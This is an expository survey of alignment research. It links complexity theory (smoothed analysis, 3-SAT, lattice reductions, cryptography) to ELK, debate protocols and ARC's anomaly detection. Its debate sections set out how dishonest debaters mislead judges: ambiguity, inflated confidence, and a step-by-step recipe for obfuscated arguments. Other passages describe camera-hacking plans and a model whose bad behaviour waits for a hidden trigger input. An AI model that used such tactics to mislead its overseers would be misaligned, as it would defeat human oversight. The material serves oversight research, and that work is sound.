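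Even a successful proof would have had little effect on practical methods. According to an appendix to the paper, it would not have made interpretability or statistical learning impossible in general. The proof would have been about a reporter whose "yes" is never wrong, but developers might accept one whose "yes" is very rarely wrong.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later tried to make a different part of the problem precise. *A computational no-coincidence principle* takes the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal idea that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics have an explanation, and turns it into a formal conjecture that people can try to prove or disprove. A disproof would undermine the hope that every striking behaviour of a neural network has an explanation, but it wouldn't rule out ways of eliciting knowledge that don't need such an explanation.

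Despite its title, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves only that one class of strategies, those indifferent between robustly capable agents, cannot guarantee an honest model. A practical solution could use a strategy outside that class, or one inside it that produces honest models nearly every time.

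## Does worst-case hardness carry over to ordinary cases in computer science?

Some problems are very hard in the worst case but easy in ordinary cases, while others are about as hard on random cases as on the worst. Hardness carries over when someone can show a specific link between the worst cases and the ordinary ones. Without such a link, worst-case results have often been a poor guide to how hard problems are in practice.

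### Three ways to measure running time

Write *T*(*x*) for the number of steps an algorithm takes on input *x*. Its worst-case running time is the largest *T*(*x*) over all inputs of a given size. Its average-case running time is the mean of *T*(*x*) when *x* comes from a stated distribution. Smoothed running time, which Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced in 2001, lies between the two. An adversary picks the worst input they can find, but random noise *r* then shifts it slightly before the algorithm runs:

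max_*x* E_*r*[*T*(*x* + *r*)]

An algorithm whose inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 might take one step on most of them and 1,000 steps on a few. The noise adds a random whole number between −5 and 5 to the input.

| Slow inputs | Worst case | Average | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 500 | 1,000 | 2 | 92 |
| Eleven, far apart | 1,000 | 12 | 92 |
| Eleven in a row, 495 to 505 | 1,000 | 12 | 1,000 |

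If only input 500 is slow, the adversary will choose it, but ten of the eleven possible shifts lead to a fast input. If a wide enough block of consecutive inputs is slow, the adversary can choose one in the middle, and every shift still leads to a slow input. In the builder-breaker game, one bad world shows only that the worst case is bad, not that similar worlds are bad too. This is why Demski worried more about counterexamples that are easy to vary.

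### Linear programming

A linear program is the problem of finding the best value of some quantity, such as profit, under linear constraints. The constraints define a many-sided shape, and if there is a best value, it occurs at one of the corners. The simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, moves from corner to corner along the edges, improving the value as it goes.

In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed linear programs on which this walk visits every corner. A two-dimensional version is to maximize *y* when 0 ≤ *x* ≤ 1 and 0.1*x* ≤ *y* ≤ 1 − 0.1*x*. The corners are (0, 0), (1, 0.1), (1, 0.9) and (0, 1), and *y* rises in that order. A single edge joins the first corner to the best one, but a walk can also visit all four, increasing *y* at every step. By rescaling the variables, Klee and Minty made Dantzig's rule for choosing the next edge lead through every corner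 in any number of dimensions, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 steps for *n* variables. For 50 variables, a computer that takes a million steps a second would need about 36 years.

In practice, the number of steps the simplex method takes is usually only a small multiple of the number of constraints. Spielman and Teng explained much of the gap between this and the worst case. They proved that a version of the method has a smoothed running time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and with 1/σ, where σ is the size of the noise. Klee and Minty's cubes resemble the lone slow input in the table, because small random changes to their coefficients remove the long path that makes the method slow. The method also does well in practice because nobody designs real problems, such as delivery schedules, to slow it down.

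The explanation is still incomplete. Random noise doesn't represent real problems faithfully, because it would replace the many coefficients that are exactly zero in them. Engineers had relied on the simplex method for more than 70 years when Huiberts (2026), in *Analyzing the simplex method by-the-book*, described it as running much faster than theory can explain. The paper offered new guarantees based on assumptions taken from the user manuals of real software.

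Klee and Minty's result also concerned one algorithm and left open whether linear programming itself was hard. Leonid Khachiyan settled that in 1979 with the ellipsoid method, whose running time is polynomial in the number of constraints, the number of variables and *L*, the number of bits needed to write the problem down. Whether an algorithm could solve linear programs in a number of arithmetic steps that doesn't depend on *L* remained open until 24 November 2026, when OpenAI released one. In the previous section's terms, Klee and Minty showed that one proposal fails in some world, but a different proposal worked in every world.

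OpenAI's papers of that day also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a fairly short path of edges always joins any two corners. This rules out a polynomial-time simplex method of the traditional kind, whatever rule it uses to choose edges. But Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the result has limited practical relevance. The smallest shape in the proof has 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions, and real software doesn't walk along exact edges. It shifts the constraints slightly, among other tricks, and Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that simplex methods with such shifts run in polynomial time. She called the edge-walking model "a gross oversimplification" and said it made the negative result possible.

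Christiano doubted that an alignment method could fail in simple cases and still work in complicated ones. The simplex method, from outside alignment, comes close to doing this, since its clean textbook version fails where the messier version used in practice succeeds. This is a reason to ask which simplifications a counterexample depends on, though it doesn't show that alignment methods will behave the same way.

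### Satisfiability

The goal in a satisfiability problem is to determine whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. In 3-SAT, the formula is a list of clauses, each with three options, such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*", and the values must satisfy every clause. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Trying every combination of *n* variables takes 2ⁿ attempts.

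Yet chip designers and software engineers routinely run solvers on formulas with millions of variables. A modern solver guesses some values and works out what follows. When it reaches a contradiction, it records a clause that rules out the combination of values that caused it. Industrial formulas describe circuits and programs that people built in modules, so a few guesses often settle thousands of other variables. Nobody can fully explain which features make these formulas easy.

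Random formulas lack this structure, and their difficulty depends on the number of clauses per variable. At about 4.27 clauses per variable, random 3-SAT formulas switch abruptly from almost always having a solution to almost never having one. Well below this density, solvers find solutions quickly, and well above it they find contradictions more easily. Close to it, a solver that can handle an industrial formula may fail on a random one a thousand times smaller, with only several hundred variables. This is partly because, for most random formulas without a solution, the kind of proof that these solvers construct has to be exponentially long, as Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988.

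Random instances can thus be much harder on average than the instances that arise in practice. For alignment, this means that solving the average case and working well enough in practice are different goals. A method might do badly on networks drawn from a convenient mathematical distribution and still work on the networks that labs train, or the reverse.

The worst case of 3-SAT also turned out to be easier than many theorists had assumed. According to the exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* above zero. OpenAI disproved it in October 2026. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the theorist Lance Fortnow gives the new running time as roughly

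2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)

Anthropic followed with its own disproof, *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), whose algorithm also counts the solutions. Within a month, Cook (2026) reported a simpler argument in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

The gain is tiny at realistic sizes. If the constant hidden in the O is 1 and logarithms are base 2, the exponent for a million variables is still about 0.97*n*. The algorithm also does not speed up every NP-complete problem. Fortnow notes that translating the travelling salesman problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables for it to help. He also warns against overreacting to the disproof. Theorists had derived many other hardness results from the hypothesis, and those results may still be true even though the hypothesis no longer supports them.

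### What decades of failure turned out to mean

The exponential time hypothesis came partly from people looking for a much faster algorithm for 3-SAT, failing to find one, and working on the assumption that none existed. This is close to the inference a pessimist draws from ARC's defeated proposals, and in this case it was wrong.

Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture of 2002 concerns puzzles in which each constraint links two variables, and the value of either one determines the value of the other. It states that it's NP-hard to tell puzzles where nearly all the constraints can hold at once from puzzles where hardly any can. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on Fortnow's website, includes OpenAI's proof of the conjecture among the 40 families of results in theoretical computer science it lists as of 7 October. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, no fast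 algorithm can even slightly beat the standard approximations unless P equals NP, so the better approximations that researchers had failed to find probably don't exist.

The mathematician Gil Kalai had run open online collaborations on two other problems, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture in 2010 and the sunflower conjecture, a question about families of sets, in 2015 and 2016. Neither settled its problem. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* that OpenAI's November papers disproved the first conjecture and proved the second. Huiberts recalls that some researchers had expected the polynomial Hirsch conjecture to be true and others had expected it to be false, but most wouldn't have bet either way.

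So years of failure showed that these problems were hard for people but gave little indication of what the answers would be. The sample is biased, because a list of solved problems leaves out the ones AI systems tried and couldn't solve. P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Even so, the results weaken any argument that worst-case alignment must be out of reach because a few researchers didn't manage it in five years.

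In the comments on *My research methodology*, Adam Shimi quoted older advice from Nancy Lynch, a theorist of distributed computing, on looking for impossibility proofs. She and her colleagues often switched between trying to prove a task impossible and trying to find an algorithm for it, because a task that looks impossible may turn out to be possible.

### When random cases are as hard as the worst

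The permanent of a square table of numbers is a sum of products, like the determinant but with only plus signs. For a table with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), it is *ad* + *bc*. The determinant is easy to compute for large tables, but nobody knows a fast way to compute the permanent. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both proved that computing the permanent is hard in an algebraic model of computation that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1979. According to Quanta Magazine, this result may or may not help with P versus NP.

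Suppose someone has a program that computes permanents correctly for 99% of tables, with all arithmetic done modulo a prime number. Richard Lipton showed in 1991 how to use such a program on any table *A*, even one of those it gets wrong:

1. Pick a random table *R* and form *A* + *R*, *A* + 2*R*, *A* + 3*R* and so on. Each of these, taken alone, is a completely random table.
2. Ask the program for their permanents. An *n* × *n* table needs *n* + 1 of them.
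3. The permanent of *A* + *tR* is a polynomial in *t* of degree at most *n*, so these values determine it. Put *t* = 0 to get the permanent of *A*.

If *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), *R* has rows (2, 1) and (5, 3), and arithmetic is modulo 7, then the permanents of *A* + *R*, *A* + 2*R* and *A* + 3*R* are 3, 4 and 6. A polynomial *p* of degree two satisfies *p*(0) = 3*p*(1) − 3*p*(2) + *p*(3), which here gives 9 − 12 + 6 = 3. Computing the permanent of *A* directly gives 4 + 6 = 10, which is also 3 modulo 7.

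The program errs on 1% of random tables, so the chance that any of the three answers is wrong is at most 3%, and repeating the procedure with new choices of *R* makes the result more reliable. Larger tables require a more accurate program, because the procedure uses the program more times. But a program that is right about nearly every table can be used to solve all of them, so if any tables are hard, a noticeable share of all tables must be hard.

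Miklós Ajtai found a similar link for lattices in 1996. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and finding a short step from one point to another can be very hard. Ajtai proved that anyone who can solve certain random lattice problems can also find fairly short steps in every lattice. Roughly, his method takes points from a given lattice and blurs them with noise until they look like a random problem. The solution to that problem then gives a way to combine the original points into a shorter step.

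In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) describes a new quantum attack on some lattices with extra algebraic structure, which new encryption standards use for efficiency. If worst-case problems on structured lattices are easier than people thought, a proof that random ones are just as hard offers less protection. Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthened the theory behind them.

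Both examples work because a procedure can turn any instance, however strange, into instances that look typical, and then recover the original answer from the answers to those. For NP-complete problems, there is evidence that no such procedure exists. Joan Feigenbaum and Fortnow, and later Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan, showed that if an NP-complete problem had such a procedure with all its questions fixed in advance, the polynomial hierarchy, a tower of complexity classes above NP, would collapse to one of its lower levels. Most theorists don't expect that collapse. The result doesn't cover procedures whose later questions depend on earlier answers. Ajtai's lattice problems aren't a counterexample, because they require only approximately short steps, and theorists don't think that version is NP-complete.

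NP-complete problems could therefore still be hard in the worst case and easy on average. Impagliazzo named this possibility Heuristica in 1995. In the corresponding case for alignment, there would be no worst-case solution but many average-case ones.

To rule out that world, someone would need to disguise the breaker's cases as ordinary ones. They might, for example, convert the predictor that reasons with a Bayes net into something indistinguishable from a normally trained network, so that any method that elicits the truth from normal networks would also elicit it from this one. Program obfuscation scrambles a program without changing what it does, but the result needn't look like anything that training produces. Christiano and colleagues expect that whatever works on realistic predictors will also work on simple ones. If correct, this would also rule out that world, but they offer it as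 a judgement, without a construction to support it.

### Cryptography, where one break is enough

Christiano has compared his method to that of cryptographers, who reject a scheme because of one good attack. They consider a scheme secure if every efficient attacker has only a negligible chance of success against a randomly chosen key. A random guess at a 128-bit key has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of being right, for example, and that doesn't count as a break. So cryptographers assume the worst about the attacker, who will search for whatever works, but average over the keys. A problem with a few impossible instances and many easy ones would be useless to them.

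Cryptographers also consider how much computation an attack requires. CIRG calls the scale of the new quantum attack "galactic". Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the current standards. The attack gains its advantage as each structured component of a lattice grows, but the standards keep that size fixed and add more components. CIRG recommended continuing the move to these standards, while choosing higher security levels and preparing alternatives. Under a strict worst-case rule, the attack might have been enough to reject the standards.

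In *My research methodology*, Christiano compares his approach to the early years of modern cryptography. He thinks researchers then worked by telling stories about how someone might learn something about a secret. These stories only gradually became definitions such as semantic security, which requires that an efficient attacker learn nothing from an encrypted message that they couldn't have worked out without it. Similarly, theorists had intuitive ideas of "cheating" and "learning" before they could define zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

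Christiano concedes that most of theoretical computer science gets through this stage quickly. He attributes this partly to academic taste, and adds that very few people have worked on alignment in his way, so the field may not be unusually slow. Another difference is that a theorist with a vague hard case, such as a network of two dense clusters joined by two links, could write out the whole network if necessary, while nobody could write out a story about the world in full. Christiano accepts that this gives theorists a better-grounded sense of what counts as a hard case, but he thinks the difference is usually one of degree.

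Wei Dai, who wrote the Crypto++ library, said in the comments that the comparison had made him much more pessimistic, and asked why it hadn't done the same to Christiano. He pointed to practical systems whose security proofs had missed real attacks. He argued that if people can't get the definitions, assumptions and proofs right for encryption, they may not manage it for alignment either. He also asked what Christiano would do if "alignment proofs" weren't feasible, or if nobody could be very confident in them.

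Christiano replied that theorists can usually describe possible attacks on a real system without much trouble, and that the problem is mostly that other people don't prioritize security. He strongly expected that if experts had ever formally examined the systems Dai mentioned, someone had described such attacks before anyone built them. He proposed SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, as a test. He guessed that people already knew of a material weakness in its security proof, or that an interested layperson could find one with moderate effort. He didn't think people in the field expected a proof to exclude every attack, and said he might become more pessimistic if he studied cases where an analysis had gone subtly wrong.

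In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) had AI agents look for attacks on published cryptographic schemes, then reviewed the candidates. Eight constructions failed at settings or claims that their designers had stated. One was a commitment that should bind its maker to a single message but could be opened as any message. Another was a voting protocol that failed to protect voters from having to reveal how they had voted. In every case the underlying mathematical assumption survived, and the flaw was in what the designers had built on it.

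The designers had missed the flaws, which supports Dai on the main point. But several were simple, which fits Christiano's view that a determined critic can find them. One was a multiplication by zero that erased what the scheme had to protect. Both views suggest that a safety argument needs critics working hard to break it.

How long a cryptographic system has survived is a less reliable guide to its security. In a joint statement of 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". They also disclosed that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses had always been there. Christiano hoped that years of failed attacks would support an alignment algorithm, but those years would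 also count for less if much stronger breakers later arrived.

Christiano also questioned whether cryptography was the right comparison. A cryptographer faces an attacker who already exists, whereas alignment is more about not creating one, and he wasn't sure that the two games work the same way. He also wanted testing as well as proofs. He would prove what could be proved, then change the training in the most damaging ways the safety argument allowed and test the resulting models extensively.

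### What alignment lacks

A cryptographer knows the distribution of keys exactly, because the scheme includes the program that generates them. Alignment researchers have no agreed distribution of AI systems. They could study the models that labs have already trained, but those are few and share many design choices, and the next generation may differ from them. A uniform distribution over all possible networks would be precise, but researchers would learn little from it about the networks that training produces. Smoothed analysis has a similar gap. To test whether a bad predictor stays bad after a small random change, researchers have to decide what counts as small, and whether to change the weights, the training data or the world that the predictor describes.

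The problem also still lacks a precise statement. Christiano is encouraged by his sense that some precise problem lies underneath, and he doesn't think solving it requires full precision.

Much of what happened in 2026 depended on having precise mathematical statements. OpenAI and Anthropic could have a computer check their disproofs of the exponential time hypothesis because the hypothesis can be stated in one sentence of mathematics. If an AI system proposed an alignment method today, people would still have to judge whether the stories about how the method could fail were plausible.

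## Can a proposal be repaired after a counterexample defeats it?

Debate is a training method in which two AI models argue about a question and a weaker judge decides who is right. A counterexample defeated it in 2020, and researchers partly repaired it in 2025 by adding an assumption about honest arguments. The builder-breaker method allows such assumptions, but the new guarantee covers fewer cases than debate's inventors had hoped.

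### Why a weak judge might be enough

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), using Go as one example. An amateur can't look at a position and tell who would win with perfect play. If every move allows ten replies and the game lasts another 20 moves, it could continue in 10²⁰ ways. But two perfect players can settle the question by playing a single game, and the amateur only has to check that they followed the rules and count the score.

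In complexity theory terms, a judge who hears from one model can check a short proof, which is enough for problems in NP. If that model has an opponent, the judge can also test claims with more layers: Alice has a move such that, whatever Bob replies, she has another move, and so on until she wins. A long enough debate covers PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps. Irving and his co-authors offered this as an analogy and didn't expect real models to reach all of PSPACE.

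The judge doesn't have to read much. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which Alice writes out the result of every step in a computation and Bob names one that he says is wrong. If there are about a million steps (2²⁰), Bob needs 20 bits to name one. The judge reads those 20 bits, plus one bit each for Alice's result at that step and the step's two inputs, for a total of 23. But Bob has to be able to find the wrong step, and the proof assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power.

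### One wrong step that nobody can find

Suppose instead that the debaters have limited computing power, and the question is whether a number with hundreds of digits is prime. The number is the product of two large primes. Both debaters learn from a quick test that it isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and neither can find them.

Alice claims that the number is prime anyway. She divides the possible values of the smaller factor into four ranges, chosen so that the factor is equally likely to be in each, and claims separately that each contains no factor. Bob knows that exactly one of these claims is false but can only guess which, so he has a 1 in 4 chance of choosing it for further debate. Alice then divides the chosen range into four in the same way. After ten rounds, the full argument would cover just over a million ranges, and Bob's chance of having reached the one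 with the factor is about one in a million. If he could reliably do better, he could factor the number.

Bob can say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest Bob can say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument in which almost every step anyone checks is right. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. They thought debate could survive the prime-number example, because a judge could learn that factors are hard to find and so give little weight to Bob's failure to find one. They worried more about arguments in their own experiments, which had no such sign that a flaw would be hard to find.

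In those experiments, people debated physics problems in place of the models, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. The first judges, hired online, often did poor work. The researchers then accepted only judges who answered all five questions on a reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debate questions would still be hard for them.

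Dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. One remedy was to let the opponent question the debater's teammate, who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. Debaters could also overstate their confidence. If the honest answer was "98% likely" and the dishonest one "99.99% likely", a judge who only picked a winner would favour the dishonest debater 98% of the time, so the researchers scored the accuracy of the probabilities instead.

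They found no such fix for obfuscated arguments, and as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics question they were studying. Their recipe is easiest to see in formal logic. To defend a false claim *F*, the dishonest debater, Alice, picks a statement *A* that is about 50% likely to be true, then asserts both *A* and "*A* implies *F*". Exactly one of these is false: "*A* implies *F*" if *A* is true, and *A* if it isn't. She can then split each claim in a similar way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

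Barnes and Christiano supported this with worked examples but did not measure how often the tactic fooled judges. When a commenter asked whether other experts could find the flaws, the reply was that they hadn't tested this systematically. The experiments therefore show that people can construct such arguments, but not how common they would be in debates between trained models.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for someone to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be right unless it has many flaws. They believed that many important decisions have no argument of either kind.

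### Prover-estimator debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024) offered a repair in which an honest debater can always win with a polynomial amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses exponentially more. But it only works for arguments small enough for the debaters to write out in full, in a form that people could judge. For a large software change, they would have to document how and why every part of the code works.

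Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, found a repair for robust arguments that doesn't require writing everything out. Alice is now the "prover", and Bob is an "estimator" who only gives probabilities:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward in proportion to the probability he gave her answer.
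2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, which can depend on whether the earlier ones are true. Together, these imply a new probability for the current claim.
4. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the gap. If it differs in the other direction, she loses by the same rule.
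5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the debate continues from step 2 with higher stakes.
6. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim directly, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob was from the human's answer.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Suppose he gives a claim a 90% probability and Alice says this is too high. If his estimates for the subclaims imply only 50%, she gains 0.4 times the stakes for that round.

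Bob can now defend himself against the prime-number argument. He gives a probability of zero that the number is prime, so Alice earns nothing at the start. He then gives the first range a 25% chance of containing the factor. If it isn't there, he gives the second range 33%, then the third 50% and the fourth 100%. These estimates imply that there is certainly a factor, which matches his first answer, and they give each range a 25% chance overall. Alice doesn't know where the factor is, so her gains and losses cancel out on average. Bob can win without finding the mistake in the argument, as long as his probabilities reflect that neither of them knows where the factor is.

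The rising stakes protect an honest Alice from a dishonest Bob. If he gives a true claim a low probability, either his later estimates will contradict that probability or he will have to carry the error down to a claim that the human judges. When Alice catches him, she gains more than she could have lost in all the earlier rounds.

The theorem combines these two results. An honest Alice can secure some reward *c* against any Bob. If Alice answers a share *s* of the questions correctly, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward to about *cs*. With *c* = 0.01, an Alice who is right 80% of the time gets at most about 0.008, so she would do better to be right every time. Bob's strategy needs computation comparable to Alice's, but the amount grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round, so she can introduce only a few at once. The main theorem in the paper's first version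 contained an error, which a revision corrected in July 2026.

### What the stability assumption gives up

An honest Alice can secure this reward only if she knows the answer to every subclaim and her argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes to the subclaims' probabilities have only a limited effect on the conclusion's probability.

To see why Alice needs this, suppose a true conclusion requires 100 subclaims to all be true. Bob falsely says that exactly one of them is wrong, and that each is equally likely to be the wrong one. His claim gives the conclusion a probability of zero, but his estimate for each subclaim is off by only one percentage point. Alice knows he is lying, but whichever subclaim she picks, she can gain only from that small error. Her honest argument does badly for much the same reason as the dishonest argument about the prime number.

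The repair therefore deals with obfuscated arguments partly by giving up on honest ones that resemble them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this limits the protocol's usefulness but doesn't make it unsafe, because Bob can still beat unstable false arguments.

They also suggest making arguments stable by supporting each claim with several independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. If each of three pieces is wrong 5% of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.7% of the time. But if all three rely on the same faulty data, the majority is still wrong 5% of the time. The protocol doesn't check that the evidence is independent, so a debate that relies on voting can become unsafe if people wrongly assume it is.

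Barnes admired the mathematics but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In the comments on the announcement, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), she pointed out that the assumption excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. She also didn't think the protocol solved the examples from 2020. A judge can stay safe by ignoring all long arguments, so she had always seen the difficulty as telling the good ones from the bad. Irving agreed with her initial assessment. Jacob Pfau questioned it, suggesting that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments hadn't realized that such arguments only prevent debate from confirming true answers.

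Nobody has measured how often true answers have stable arguments, so it is unclear how much the assumption rules out. Barnes found exceptions easy to think of but said they might be rare. She added that the honest debaters in her experiments could perhaps have made more use of independent evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that questions divide into those settled by mathematical proofs, which computers can check, and those that rest on noisy evidence, which debate can handle. Scientists who combine the results of many studies already test for something like stability by leaving out one study at a time to see how much the conclusion changes.

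Stating the assumption openly lets people check it for a particular kind of question. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* includes stability among the conditions that must hold before anyone could rely on the method. It also includes good human input, because judges who make systematic errors could reward the wrong answers. Irving also said in the comments that Bob has to know what Alice knows. If she is a much stronger model, she may be able to hide things from him.

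### Tests and successor protocols

By the theorem, a good strategy for Bob exists, but training may not find it. The proof constructs the strategy with a procedure that requires the correct answer at every step, so developers couldn't run it on the questions for which they need debate.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried ordinary training instead. They used small Llama models (1 to 8 billion parameters) and questions about long reading passages. In the main experiment, Bob's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear improvement. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and training barely changed her behaviour. In a sample debate from a larger model, her subclaims had little to do with the claim she was supposed to defend.

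Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models can learn through training, but they don't regard the result as a refutation. Their debates were shallow, and they didn't measure obfuscation. The models couldn't break a claim into sensible parts, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the repair works for models that can.

Experiments with other forms of debate have had mixed results. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), judges' accuracy did not improve significantly in two studies with human debaters, but it rose by about 4% in one that trained models to debate. Irving thinks most experiments since 2020 have been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments.

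There has been more progress in theory. The 2025 guarantee holds on average over many questions, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues believed this limitation was necessary. Li, Xun and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, removed it in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) with a protocol that works for each individual question.

In the new protocol, Alice says which subclaims are true, and Bob first calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in them. If it is too sensitive, she loses immediately. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument, and the debate continues from there. Suppose Alice's conclusion is false and rests on 99 subclaims, such as whether each of 99 published papers is correct and supports it:

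| Alice's argument | Fewest false subclaims that could overturn it | Chance that Bob's pick is one of them |
|---|---|---|
| All 99 must be true, and she says they are | 1 | 1% |
| A majority must be true, and she says 50 are | 1 | 2% |
| A majority must be true, and she says 66 are | 17 | 26% |

If every claim in a five-level debate resembles the last row, Bob catches Alice in at least one of about every 900 debates on average, so about 2,600 debates would give a 95% chance of catching her. Checking everything would mean judging 99⁵ claims, or about 9.5 billion. If every claim resembles the first row, debate saves no work compared with checking everything.

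Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol of this kind can do substantially better if it uses only people's answers to questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had left open whether stability was necessary. This result suggests it is, unless researchers can use some knowledge of how people reach their judgements or exploit the limits on Alice's computing power.

A different approach leads to a similar condition. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, by Ziyi Guan, Yael Tauman Kalai and colleagues (2026), describes a method for questioning a single model, instead of assuming that one of two debaters is honest. The method repeatedly restores the model to a saved state so that it can't adapt its answers to earlier questions. In an experiment with an image classifier as the judge, the method consulted the judge about 76 times, while a direct calculation would have needed up to 67 million.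 But it works only for calculations whose result stays the same when a small share of the judge's answers are wrong.

### Five years from break to repair

The prover-estimator protocol came about five years after the report of obfuscated arguments. Anyone who concluded in the meantime that debate couldn't be repaired, because nobody had a fix, would have been too pessimistic. The belief that an average-case guarantee was the best possible lasted only until the year after the protocol appeared.

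The counterexample also helped researchers find the repair. Barnes and Christiano had already written that people could trust arguments that were robust to a few flaws, and stability is a precise version of that condition. Their counterexample still defeats the original hope that debate could verify any conclusion with a human-understandable argument, however long. One partial repair also doesn't show how often researchers can rescue a defeated proposal, since debate is a useful example here because someone partly repaired it.

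Fully repairing debate wouldn't solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) either. Christiano and colleagues argued in 2021 that it wouldn't, because training might give a model knowledge that AI-assisted science couldn't teach people at a competitive cost. Barnes said that even a better debate protocol "wouldn't get us to full ELK", because models may still know things they can't support with an argument humans could understand.

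## What has the Alignment Research Center done since 2022?

Since the contest for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has moved away from training a model to answer questions honestly. It now tries to predict what a neural network will do by analysing its structure, without trusting the network's answers or assuming that its past behaviour will continue. ARC still wants methods that work whatever training produces. But most of its results are for networks with random weights, and it hasn't yet explained a trained network with only 432 parameters.

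### Looking for unusual reasons

ARC's first new goal was *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which means flagging an output that looks good for an unusual reason. In the SmartVault, the camera normally shows a diamond because the diamond is there. If a plan hacks the camera, the predictor still forecasts a picture of a diamond, but through different calculations. Developers with a precise account of the normal calculations could notice that it no longer explained the forecast. They wouldn't need to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones, the step that caused problems for most ELK proposals.

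The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (November 2025) explains that the approach depends on the cameras being good enough that an AI can fool them only deliberately. If the cameras sometimes showed a false picture by accident during training, false pictures would count as normal.

ARC also needed a definition of a "reason", and it proposed the *heuristic explanation*, a formal argument that supports a numerical estimate without proving it. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 when "*x*₁ and *x*₂" and "*x*₂ and *x*₃" are both true, and each input is independently true half the time. If the two conditions were independent, the circuit would output 1 with probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The correct probability is 1/8, because *x*₂ appears in both conditions, so only three inputs have to be true. A heuristic explanation starts by presuming that the conditions are independent and then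 specifies where that presumption fails, which here is at *x*₂.

For a large network, the explanation might be as long as the network itself and just as hard to read. ARC intends an algorithm, rather than a person, to read it and compute the estimate, whereas most interpretability researchers want people to understand the network at least partially.

Anomaly detection itself has made little progress. Winer wrote in June 2026 that nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that he couldn't begin to explain how it would work. Many of his colleagues were still optimistic, but they had mostly set the project aside while they tried to understand why models perform well.

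### Estimating very small risks

A network has countless behaviors, and an algorithm that searches for explanations could use up its computing budget explaining unimportant ones. ARC chose what to explain by defining a catastrophe and working backwards from it. This led to *low probability estimation*, the problem of estimating how often a model would do something disastrous when that is far too rare to measure by testing.

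*Competing with sampling* describes how developers might use such estimates. They would first build a catastrophe detector, perhaps a group of trusted models that investigate each output at length. This detector would be too slow to run on everything the main model does. During training, they would search for the kinds of input most likely to make the main model set off the detector, and adjust the model to make that less likely.

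Random sampling works poorly for this search. If one output in a trillion is catastrophic, a developer who samples a billion outputs has about a 0.1% chance of finding a catastrophic one. Some triggers are even harder to sample. A model might behave well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a factoring contest. Developers who can't factor the number can't produce that input.

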